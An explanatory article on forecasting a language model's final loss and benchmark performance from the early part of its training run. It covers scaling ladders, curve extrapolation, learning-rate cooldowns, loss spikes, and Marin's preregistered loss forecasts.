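# Predicting a Finished Language Model's Abilities from Its Unfinished Training Run

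## What can be measured while a model is still training?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its developer trains it by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, over a run that can last weeks or months. Throughout the run, the developer can record how well the model predicts text and test saved copies of it. Forecasting from an unfinished run means using these measurements, along with records of earlier runs, to estimate what the model will be able to do once training ends.

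Forecasts matter most for abilities that could do harm. If a developer had good reason, a third of the way through a run, to expect that the finished model would significantly help someone attack computer networks, it could spend the remaining weeks building safeguards or stop the run so that the dangerous model never existed. Testing the finished model comes too late to stop the run, because the weights already exist and thieves can copy them. Such forecasts may not be reliable, however. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from models that predict text less well.

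Pretraining is the longest stage of training. A program called the tokenizer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. The model processes these tokens in batches. After each batch, an algorithm updates the weights so that the model would have given a slightly higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Each small update is called a step.

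*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) documents one small training run in unusual detail. The model has 1.61 billion parameters. Training it on 400 billion tokens took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of active training on 48 graphics processors. Two thirds of the text was general web pages, and the rest was educational web pages, code, and mathematics and science. Developers call the sources and their proportions the data mix.

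### Loss

Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and suppose that the model, having got as far as "is", gives the token "Paris" a probability of 0.5. The loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability: −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The unit is the nat. With a probability of 0.9 the loss would have been 0.11, and with 0.01 it would have been 4.61, so a model pays heavily for treating the right answer as unlikely. Pretraining loss is the average over all N tokens in a stretch of text:

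loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

A lower loss is better. A model that spread its guesses evenly over OPEN-1B's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would have a loss of ln 128,256, or about 11.8 nats per token. OPEN-1B finished at 2.58. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 13, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

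It makes a difference which text the average runs over. Training loss comes free with every step, since the algorithm has to compute it on the current batch in order to adjust the weights. But each batch is a fresh sample of the data mix, and some samples are harder than others. Held-out loss is the same average on text that the developer has kept out of training. If the developer uses the same held-out text every time, any change in the reading comes from the model. In OPEN-1B the two measures told rather different stories:

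| Tokens processed | Training loss (mean of 2,000 steps) | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 2.76 | 2.78 |
| 150 billion | 2.56 | 2.65 |
| 250 billion | 2.66 | 2.61 |
| 400 billion | 2.60 | 2.58 |

The training loss was higher at the end of the run than at 150 billion tokens, although the held-out loss fell throughout. Donaghy and colleagues attributed the difference to the uneven batches. When they fitted the same simple curve to both series, it accounted for 93% of the variation in held-out loss but only 71% of the variation in training loss. They based their claims about progress on the held-out loss and used the training loss to check stability.

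A held-out loss depends on the text used to measure it. According to *Byte Language Models* (2026), the small validation set for OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 18,523 documents from web crawls, books, Reddit, program code, Wikipedia and academic papers. A loss of 2.58 on that set does not indicate the same performance as a loss of 2.58 on a different one.

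The tokenizer matters too. One that cuts text into longer tokens leaves the model fewer guesses to make, but harder ones, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. Researchers therefore often convert the loss into bits per byte, which spreads it over the length of the text in bytes. The conversion, in the form that appears in *Parameter Golf* (2026), is:

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (bytes per token × ln 2)

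Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. If a token covers four bytes on average, a loss of 2.58 nats per token is 2.58 ÷ (4 × 0.693), or 0.93 bits per byte. Many papers treat the result as independent of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists that belief first among its myths.

### Compute, learning rate and checkpoints

Developers state the size of a run in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (roughly, single additions and multiplications) that it takes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard approximation:

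compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The six in the rule stands for the operations per parameter for each token: about two when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the algorithm works out how to correct it. For example, Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 7 billion tokens of text (*delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*). The rule gives 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for this model, close to the 3 × 10²⁰ on its model card. Compute is convenient for forecasting because the developer decides the total in advance and so always knows what fraction of the run is complete.

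The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the learning-rate schedule sets how that rate changes during the run. In OPEN-1B, the rate climbed for the first 667 steps and then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. In Marin's Delphi models, it climbed for the first 10% of the run, stayed level, and then fell in a straight line to zero over the last 20%. This final lowering, called the cooldown, usually brings a marked drop in loss, so a measurement taken before the cooldown makes the model look worse than it will be when training ends.

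A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in the run. OPEN-1B has one for every 100 steps, about 800 in total, while Du and colleagues saved one about every 43 billion tokens. The Allen Institute released every intermediate checkpoint of the models in *Olmo 3* (2025). Researchers can use these archives to test a forecasting method by hiding everything after, say, the first fifth of a finished run, forecasting the rest and comparing the forecast with what happened.

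### From loss to abilities

People care about whether a language model can answer a medical question or write a working program, not about its loss. The usual measure of such abilities is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, consists of four-option multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level, so blind guessing earns about 25%. GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a described event.

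OPEN-1B's performance varied across benchmarks at its final loss of 2.58. It scored 48.6% on HellaSwag, a fair result on questions about everyday events, and 25.9% on MMLU's exam questions, barely above guessing. It solved 1.5% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems.

A model's pretraining loss does not determine its benchmark score. Du and colleagues start from the fact that the probability a model gives to a correct answer is exp(−loss), where the loss is the one on that answer after that question. Pretraining loss has the same form, but it averages over every token in every document. Documents differ in how hard they are to predict, and the training text may contain nothing that resembles the question. Researchers therefore have to find any connection between average loss and benchmark score by experiment. Du and colleagues found a close one when they kept the text, the tokenizer and the model's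 design the same.

Researchers can run a benchmark on any checkpoint, not only the last. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores from several checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on a test of how-to instructions. The model scored 0.09 at step 9,000, 7.10 at step 187,000 and 10.43 at the end of pretraining. After a further phase called midtraining, it scored 22.29, a larger gain than in all of pretraining.

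### Pretrained and post-trained models

After pretraining, some models go through midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as an intermediate phase on more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text, mixed with general text. It is shorter than pretraining and longer than the fine-tuning that follows.

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions in the same style. Post-training turns it into a model people can talk to. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the post-training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The model first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned from example answers. It was then trained on people's or other models' preferences between answers, and finally with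 reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. The developers of Apertus, another open model, put reinforcement learning before the preference stage.

OLMo 3's developers made three models from one pretrained model with 7 billion parameters: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one trained with reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model therefore does not have a single finished form for a forecaster to predict, because its final abilities depend partly on decisions that the developer may not have made yet.

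### The three links

A forecast of the finished model from an unfinished run is a chain with three links:

1. From the run prefix, meaning the part of the run completed so far, to the final loss.
2. From the final loss to the benchmark score of the pretrained model.
3. From that score to the abilities of the post-trained model.

Each link takes the previous estimate as its input, so an error in one passes to the next. If a forecaster expects too low a final loss, the curve that turns losses into scores will return too high a score. The size of that error depends on how steep the curve is at that point, and the curve also has its own error. The two errors can cancel out, but forecasters can't rely on that. Lourie and colleagues observe that attempts to predict benchmark scores inherit and compound the difficulties of predicting loss.

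The step from base model to post-trained model may well be the hardest to predict. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares signals from two base models with each model's gains on individual problems after a new round of post-training. The best signal had a correlation of 0.36 with the gains for one model and 0.17 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

### Two sources of evidence

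For the first link a forecaster has two kinds of evidence to draw on, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, separate them clearly. One is the run's own past. The forecaster fits a curve to the prefix and extends it, or hands the prefix to a model that has learned what such curves tend to do. The other is a scaling ladder, a series of smaller models that the developer trains to the end by one recipe at increasing compute. A formula fitted to their final losses, a scaling law, then gives a prediction for the large model. The most widely used version, as Lourie and colleagues write it, is:

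loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here *p* is the number of parameters, *d* is the number of training tokens, and the Greek letters are fitted constants. As the model and its training data grow, the two fractions shrink and the predicted loss approaches ε, the irreducible loss, without falling below it.

A ladder of smaller training runs can take little compute compared with the largest run. If data grow in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 1,024 runs with 34 million. Marin's Delphi ladder ranges from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and Marin reports that a preregistered forecast from the smaller models came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss.

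Fitting a scaling law to small runs is also easy to get wrong. Lourie and colleagues found no reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, laws fitted to separate samples of small runs agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied so much.

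The prefix comes from the model being predicted, so it reflects that model's actual data and any faults in the run, but it lacks the end of training, including the cooldown. The ladder runs are complete, but they trained smaller models. It makes sense to use both, and Li and Liu (2026) did so in *Meta Models* on a live run, Marin's public training of a model with about 535 billion parameters. On 25 August 2026 they froze a forecast based on four ladder runs and five readings from the first 3.84% of the large run. Over the next 14 checkpoints, their forecast of held-out loss was off by 0.0216 on average, compared with 0.0576 for Marin's own scaling law, which used the same four ladder runs but no prefix.

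Without the five early readings, Li and Liu's method had an average error of 0.0788, worse than Marin's law, so the readings clearly helped. Li and Liu concede that it is less clear whether adding the ladder to these readings helped. They also settled the scoring rules only after the first two checkpoints were available. The last of the 14 checkpoints is only 14.61% of the way through the run, far from the final loss.

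## How well can the final loss be predicted from the early part of a run?

The simplest forecast of the final loss extends a curve fitted to the run prefix. The usual curve is a power law that levels off above a floor:

L(t) = E + B·t^(−β)

L(t) is the loss at point t, where t can be a number of steps or tokens, or a fraction of the whole run. E is the irreducible loss. B is the gap between the curve and E at t = 1, and β sets how quickly the gap shrinks as t grows. With β = 0.3, each doubling of t leaves 81% of the gap. If t is a fraction of the run, the run ends at t = 1, so the forecast of the final loss is E + B.

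A computer fits the curve by searching for the values of E, B and β that make the differences between the curve and the readings as small as possible. A forecaster could also fit it by hand, by subtracting a guessed E from every reading and taking logarithms, which turns the formula into a straight line, ln(L − E) = ln B − β·ln t. If the guess for E is too high, the points bend downwards at the late end, and if it is too low, they flatten out. The best E is the one that makes the points straightest. It makes sense to leave the very start of the run out of the fit, because the formula gives an infinite loss at t = 0, while an untrained model starts near the loss from giving every token equal probability, which was 11.8 nats for OPEN-1B's vocabulary.

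Researchers were extending learning curves long before large language models existed. Lourie and colleagues begin their history with a 1993 paper by Corinna Cortes and colleagues, *Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence*, whose title names the quantities that correspond to E and β. Researchers first studied how a model improves with more data, then turned to parameters and compute once web-scale text was available. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the pretraining loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude. Forecasting from a scaling ladder is based on that result.

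### Other curve shapes

The power law is one choice among several. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* compares four shapes on midtraining runs that start from Marin's Delphi models. The runs differ in the compute behind the starting model, the data mix and the learning rate, and the loss in question is held-out loss on mathematical text. Every shape has the same frame:

L(τ) = F + A·g(τ)

Here τ is the fraction of the run completed, and g falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, so F is the predicted final loss and A is the total drop in loss over the run. Each g is a simpler function h rescaled to have these endpoints: g(τ) = (h(τ) − h(1)) / (h(0) − h(1)).

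| Shape | h(τ) | How the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Log | −ln(τ + s) | A sharp early drop, then a long tail that flattens slowly |
| Exponential | e^(−rτ) | A fast drop, then almost nothing |
| Power | (τ + s)^(−a) | A heavier tail, which can still be bending late in the run |
| Rational | 1 / (1 + (τ/t₀)^b) | A quick drop with a smooth shoulder, then flat |

The letters s, r, a, t₀ and b are fitted constants. The power shape is again the standard form, with an offset s that keeps the loss finite at the start.

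Choosing a shape for the loss curve means assuming how the loss will behave in the rest of the run. Suppose a run makes half of its total drop in loss in the first tenth of training. Halfway through training, 3% of the drop remains if the curve is exponential, and 15% if it is logarithmic.

The study tests each shape on finished runs by hiding everything after a chosen prefix. It scores a shape by the average absolute gap between F and the actual final loss over all the runs, and also reports the worst single error. To fit the curve, it minimises either the absolute errors or the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a single outlier has less influence on the curve.

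The study then picks the shape with the lowest error for each compute scale and prefix length. This helps show which shapes suit which runs. But it also makes the method look a little more accurate than it would be in practice, because a forecaster has to choose a shape during the run, before the final loss is known.

### Two curves that agree early and part late

Even the right shape leaves a problem, and a worked example shows how big it is. Take two power laws, with t as the fraction of the run:

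Curve 1: L(t) = 1.80 + 0.20·t^(−0.30)

Curve 2: L(t) = 1.520 + 0.428·t^(−0.20)

| Fraction of the run | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Curve 1 minus curve 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.596 | 2.595 | 0.001 |
| 0.02 | 2.447 | 2.456 | −0.009 |
| 0.03 | 2.373 | 2.383 | −0.010 |
| 0.05 | 2.291 | 2.299 | −0.008 |
| 0.10 | 2.199 | 2.198 | 0.001 |
| 0.30 | 2.087 | 2.065 | 0.022 |
| 0.60 | 2.033 | 1.994 | 0.039 |
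| 1.00 | 2.000 | 1.948 | 0.052 |

Between 1% and 10% of the run, the two forecast curves never differ by more than 0.011 nats, but by the end they are 0.052 nats apart. That gap is larger than the drop in OPEN-1B's held-out loss over its last 150 billion tokens, which was 0.03 nats.

A forecaster at the 10% mark probably couldn't tell from the training loss which curve the run was on. In OPEN-1B, uneven batches moved 2,000-step averages of the loss by as much as 0.1 nats, about ten times the largest early gap between the curves. Held-out loss on a fixed text is steadier, but there is no reason to expect a real run to follow the formula to within a hundredth of a nat. The forecast would be even harder if curve 2 were 0.005 lower everywhere, which would shrink the largest early gap to about 0.006 and widen the final one to 0.057.

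The reason is that the prefix shows the height and slope of the curve quite clearly and its bend only faintly. Measure the slope against ln t, so that it gives the rate at which the loss falls as training grows by a constant factor. At 3% of the run the slope is 0.172 for curve 1 and 0.173 for curve 2. The formula ties the floor to these quantities:

E = L − slope/β

The floor is 2.373 − 0.172/0.30, or 1.80, for curve 1 and 2.383 − 0.173/0.20, or about 1.52, for curve 2. The heights and slopes are nearly identical, so nearly all of the 0.28 difference between the floors comes from β. In the readings, β shows up only in how fast the slope shrinks. From 1% to 10% of the run, the slope falls by 50% for curve 1 and by 37% for curve 2, so a forecaster has to measure changes in the slope of a noisy line to tell the curves apart.

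So the prefix barely constrains the irreducible loss. It constrains the final loss better, because errors in E and B partly cancel. The two curves' irreducible losses differ by 0.28, but their final losses differ by only 0.052. The errors cancel less the further the curves are extrapolated, and at ten times the planned length the curves would be 0.11 apart.

Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 small runs each, with models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, and the fitted curves diverged for the same reason. These curves track loss across model sizes instead of over the course of one run, but the formula has the same structure, a floor plus terms that shrink. Lourie and colleagues conclude that estimates of the floor, or irreducible loss, are unreliable until the losses get close to it.

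Assumptions about the irreducible loss, the floor that loss approaches as size grows, can affect practical decisions such as which model design to use. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design of language models. The pre-norm version rescales the model's internal signals before each main operation, and the post-norm version rescales them after. Pre-norm did better at every size they considered reliable. When they let each version have its own irreducible loss, the fitted laws predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at some size beyond those tested. When they made the two share one irreducible loss, the laws predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead, though neither version had come near the floor in these runs.

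### Borrowing the shape from finished runs

If the prefix isn't enough to estimate β, a forecaster can also use data from finished runs. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* does a version of this. Besides fitting each run separately, it fits one regression to many runs, with compute scale, data mix and learning rate as inputs. The runs share the constants that determine how the curve bends, so those constants don't have to be estimated from a single noisy prefix.

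A scaling ladder goes further and uses no readings from the large run at all. The law from the previous section has one term for parameters and one for training tokens, but for a given amount of compute there is a best way to split it between them. As Lourie and colleagues show, the loss at that best split depends on compute C alone:

loss = ε + A·C^(−α), where α = ικ/(ι + κ)

If ι and κ are both 0.3, then α is 0.15 and each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the remaining loss above the floor.

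The forecaster needs several models at each compute budget, some large and trained on little text, others small and trained on a lot. Researchers call this an isoFLOP grid, and it is used to find the best split between parameters and tokens. A ladder in which parameters and tokens always grow in the same proportion would take less compute, but the two terms of the law would shrink together, and the fit could hardly separate them. Marin's Delphi ladder has an isoFLOP grid. One of its models has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter, whereas the largest Delphi model was trained on 25 tokens per parameter.

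Developers have drawn wrong conclusions from ladders before. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than training text, and Lourie and colleagues say the first generation of very large models was under-trained as a result. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the contradiction to choices of method that most affect small models, such as the length of the warmup and whether the researchers tuned the settings separately at each size.

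Small models are the easiest to tune badly. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings at each model size and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A forecaster who tries a few settings per size will therefore tend to overstate the loss of the smallest models more than that of the larger ones, which tilts the fitted line. Errors at the smallest and largest sizes in the fit affect the extrapolation more than errors in the middle. Decaying the learning rate at the end of each run also helped, cutting the squared error on larger models by 98%.

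Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, found that fitting scaling laws to a ladder's intermediate checkpoints as well as its finished runs made the forecasts substantially more accurate. Each checkpoint adds a data point for a model of the same size trained on less text, without any further training. However, these checkpoints haven't been through a cooldown.

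### Marin's registered forecasts

The strongest public test of a ladder is a forecast published before the large run, when nobody can adjust the method to fit the result. Marin published one for the largest Delphi model. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the model has 24.96 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens in 74,883 steps, which comes to about 10²³ FLOP. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 1/300 of the run's compute. On a loss of 2.3 nats, 0.2% would be about 0.005 nats, a tenth of the gap between the two curves in the worked example.

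The recipe is probably part of the reason Delphi's ladder of runs could extrapolate so far when Lourie and colleagues' small-scale fits diverged. Delphi's runs share one architecture, one tokenizer and one data mix of web pages, code and scientific text. The learning rate follows a fixed rule as the runs get longer, so Marin didn't need to retune the large run. One factor in that rule cuts the rate to about a fifth of its reference value for a run of 628 billion tokens. Delphi's small runs were also much bigger than models of 4 to 34 million parameters, which may have put them far enough down the loss curve to show where it flattens out.

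*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits the law to starting models of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and tests it on those at 10²¹ and 10²². Lowering the upper limit of the fit on the interactive page makes the held-out predictions worse, and removing enough rungs makes the fit collapse, which gives some idea of how much depends on the ladder's top rung. The page also offers a simpler law with no floor, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Because that line keeps falling, it predicts too low a loss at very large compute. A forecast therefore needs the floor, even though it is the hardest part of the law to estimate.

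Marin's next large run used a different architecture, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the model can be large without a matching amount of compute. It had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active for any one token, and took about 10²³ FLOP to train. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered forecast as a loss of 2.252. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the final loss was within 1% of the forecast, which puts it between about 2.229 and 2.275. Backlist, the website that collected Liang's post, summarised the result as the run beating its forecast.

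Most of the loss is a floor that no amount of training removes, so even a 1% error in the forecast can be large compared with the improvement still to come. In the first of the two example curves, the loss falls by only 2.3% over the entire second half of the run, so a 1% error equals nearly half of that improvement. A final loss below the forecast is good news for a team that wants a capable model, but it is dangerous for anyone relying on the forecast to rule out a harmful ability.

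Unlike Delphi's result, the mixture-of-experts result is evidence that the approach can still work after a change of architecture, if the team repeats the work for the new recipe. Hall credits that recipe with a theoretical 6.7-fold speedup over the Delphi recipe, so the team could not simply reuse the constants from the Delphi ladder.

Marin, which joined the organisation Open Athena in 2025, then made the test harder with the model of about 535 billion parameters that Li and Liu used for their own forecast. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's final score on Paloma, a collection of held-out texts from many sources. By the standard rule, training 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 25 times the compute of the earlier large runs.

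About two weeks into the run, Hall described it as "lining up with our predictions". Such early agreement can be weak evidence about the final loss because, as the two-curve example shows, curves with quite different endpoints can agree closely for the first tenth of a run. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, dates the end of pretraining to 5 November 2026. He marks several changes along the training-loss curve, including two to the data mix and two increases in the length of text the model processes at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. A curve fitted to the early training loss and extended to the end does not account for such changes.

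### Loss spikes

All of these methods assume that training stays stable. Sometimes the loss jumps suddenly, which developers call a loss spike. It usually falls back soon, and if it returns to its old curve, the forecaster can treat the spike as an outlier, either by removing it or by fitting with a robust loss such as the Huber loss.

Marin published a detailed account of training a 32-billion-parameter model, a run that eventually ran into trouble. It used a scaled-up version of a recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters. Training went broadly as expected for about 70,000 steps, though with many more spikes than the smaller model had shown. The team recalls that when they posted the loss curve, some outsiders told them the run was already doomed, while others thought it was probably fine. The prevailing advice was that spikes were acceptable if the model recovered quickly and the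 overall trajectory didn't change.

The team tried three fixes during the run. Spikes tended to follow unusually large gradients (the gradient determines which way the weights move), so at about step 56,400 they lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. At about step 72,200 they began to clip any weight update that was far larger than the recent average. They also set the program to skip such updates. The fixes made the spikes less severe but did not eliminate them.

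At step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes became unavoidable. The team restarted from the checkpoint with a rebuilt record of recent updates, but the spikes came back after a few thousand steps. Switching to a different optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, also failed to stop them for long. The team then changed the architecture by adding QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that a transformer compares to determine which earlier tokens are relevant. They kept the rest of the weights from step 80,000. The loss jumped at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes did not return. The finished model had trained on about 6.4 trillion tokens over 192,000 steps.

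A forecaster fitting a curve at step 70,000, more than a third of the way through the run, would have seen a trajectory that still looked sound, but training broke down 10,000 steps later. Other runs without QK-Norm had also been stable, including Marin's model with 8 billion parameters and a trial run at 70 billion, more than twice the size of the model that failed. A ladder can give a good estimate of the loss a large run will reach if it trains normally, but it may not show whether the run will train normally. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, describes a family of mixture-of-experts models that trained without any loss spikes. Its developers used the smaller models as a ladder to check the data pipeline, architecture and infrastructure before they trained the largest.

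A jump in the training loss can come from the order of the data rather than a failure of the model. Near step 190,000, during the first attempt at a cooldown for Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, although the team had not changed the data mix. The held-out losses did not move. The cause was the shuffle, the procedure that sets the order of the training documents. It had placed related documents close together, so a long stretch of text differed in difficulty from the text before it. Marin went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with a better shuffle, and the shift did not recur.

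## How does the learning-rate schedule distort a mid-run reading?

Extrapolating an early loss curve works only if the loss keeps following the same pattern, and in most large runs the learning-rate cooldown breaks that pattern. How far earlier readings understate the finished model's performance depends on the schedule.

### Why the loss falls with the learning rate

The training algorithm estimates the gradient from a single batch of text, so every update contains some random error. At a high learning rate, these errors keep the weights fluctuating around their best values, which raises the loss. A model with a single weight is enough to calculate by how much.

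Let w be the distance of that weight from its best value, and let the loss above the minimum be ½hw², where h is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises on either side. At each step the algorithm subtracts the learning rate η times a noisy gradient, which is hw plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ²:

new w = (1 − ηh)·w − η·error

Square both sides and average over many runs. The error has nothing to do with w, so the cross term averages to zero:

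average of new w² = (1 − ηh)² × average of w² + η²σ²

The factor (1 − ηh)² pulls the weight in towards its best value and η²σ² pushes it out again. They balance when the average of w² equals ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)). Multiplying by ½h gives the loss that the noise adds:

excess loss = ησ² / (4 − 2ηh), or about ησ²/4 when ηh is small

With h = 1 and σ² = 4, the excess loss is 0.105 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.010 at a rate of 0.01, so cutting the rate tenfold removes about nine tenths of it. The curvature h barely affects the excess loss, because in a steeper valley the weight strays less from the minimum but the same distance adds more loss.

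The curvature does determine how long the loss takes to reach its new level. After the cut to 0.01, the remaining gap halves about every 35 steps. If the valley were a hundred times flatter, each halving would take about 3,500 steps. A real model has both steep and flat directions, so its loss drops quickly after a cut and then drifts down for a long time. The flat directions also make it impractical to train at a low rate from the start, since at a tenth of the rate the weight needs about ten times as many steps to get near its best value.

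Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, did the same calculation for many weights and got ¼·η·Tr Σ, where Tr Σ is the variance of the gradient noise summed over all the weights. The result is approximate for real networks and optimizers. It assumes that the noise changes slowly, and for optimizers that rescale each weight's update, the noise must be measured after the rescaling.

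*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) describes the loss landscape as a steep valley with a river at the bottom. At a high learning rate the weights bounce between the slopes while moving slowly downstream, and during the cooldown they settle toward the river. The paper supports this by measuring the loss along straight lines between pairs of checkpoints. Between two checkpoints from the high-rate phase, the loss dips and rises again, as it would between opposite slopes of a valley, while between two from the cooldown it falls steadily. Researchers disagree about the landscape, though. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) contrasts the river valley with another account of the same loss curves, based on the theory of convex functions.

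While training its 8-billion-parameter model, the Marin team lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak over a trillion tokens, then found it had time for more training and raised the rate again within 2,000 steps. The loss jumped, then settled slightly below its level before the cooldown. Most of the drop in loss during the cooldown therefore depended on the rate staying low, although the team changed the data mix at the same time.

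### Constant, cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

Nearly all schedules start with a short warmup, and they differ in what follows. A constant schedule holds the rate at its peak to the end. A cosine schedule starts lowering it straight away, along half a wave:

η = η_max × [(1 + a)/2 + ((1 − a)/2) × cos(πx)]

Here x is the fraction of the run completed and a is the final rate as a share of the peak, usually 0.1. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. Developers like it because they can start the decay from any checkpoint saved at the peak rate, so they don't have to fix the length of the run in advance.

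The table gives the learning rate as a share of its peak. The WSD column is calculated for a linear decay to zero over the last 20% of the run, as in Marin's Delphi models.

| Fraction of the run | Constant | Cosine | WSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Excess loss is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the same figures also approximate how much of it remains in a reading. A quarter of the way through training, both the cosine run and the WSD run still have nearly all of their excess loss.

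In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters under all three kinds of schedule and a linear decline, using the same text and the same peak rate. At each size, the runs that lowered the rate finished with losses within about 0.02 nats of one another. The constant-rate run finished 0.071 nats above the best of them at 1 billion parameters and 0.127 above at 8 billion. Whether a cooldown is coming seems to matter much more to the final loss than the shape of the cooldown.

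A WSD run and a constant-rate run are identical until the cooldown begins. A curve fitted to the plateau would therefore predict the final loss of the constant-rate run, even if it extrapolated perfectly. In Yano and colleagues' experiment, that forecast would have been too high by 0.071 for the smaller model and 0.113 for the larger, compared with the WSD run whose learning rate fell to zero. Both errors are larger than the final gap between the two power laws in the previous section. On the first of those curves, the last fifth of the run would lower the loss by 0.014 at a constant rate. A cooldown that lowered it by a further 0.071 would bring the total drop to 0.085, six times as much.

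*Through the River* (2025) names this difficulty of forecasting from the plateau as a key limitation of WSD.

A cosine run has no sudden drop, so the error is easier to overlook. The learning rate falls by only 13% of its peak value in the first quarter of the run and by another 64% in the next two quarters. A power law fitted to the first quarter therefore includes almost none of the extra fall in loss that comes from lowering the rate, while one fitted to the first half includes some of it as if it were ordinary progress.

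Scaling ladders avoid this problem only if every rung completes the same schedule as the large run. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, point out that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their 2022 scaling law to runs that had completed a cosine schedule. The law does not carry over well to other schedules, or to a cosine run that stops early.

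### Checkpoints against finished runs

A checkpoint saved 40 billion tokens into a longer run differs from a model whose whole run was 40 billion tokens, even if the architecture and the text are identical. To measure the difference, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained one model on 160 billion tokens and saved its weights at 20 and 40 billion. They also trained separate models on 20 and 40 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. The 40-billion-token checkpoint was a quarter of the way through its run, where a cosine schedule would still have the learning rate at 87% of its peak.

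The researchers tested all four models in two ways. First, they measured each model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag, with no further training, and called this the upstream score. Second, they fine-tuned each model on 100,000 worked answers and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They scored this second test by pass@16, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled solutions was correct.

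| Model | Upstream score | MATH Level 1, Pass@16 | MATH Level 2, Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full run | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, full run | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

The checkpoints trail by about a third of a point on the upstream score, which a forecaster could ignore. But the 40-billion-token checkpoint solves only about half as many MATH Level 1 problems as the finished model. The long run also does worse on both levels of MATH at 40 billion tokens than at 20 billion, so anyone following it by those scores would have concluded that it was getting worse at mathematics, although its upstream score rose by three points in between.

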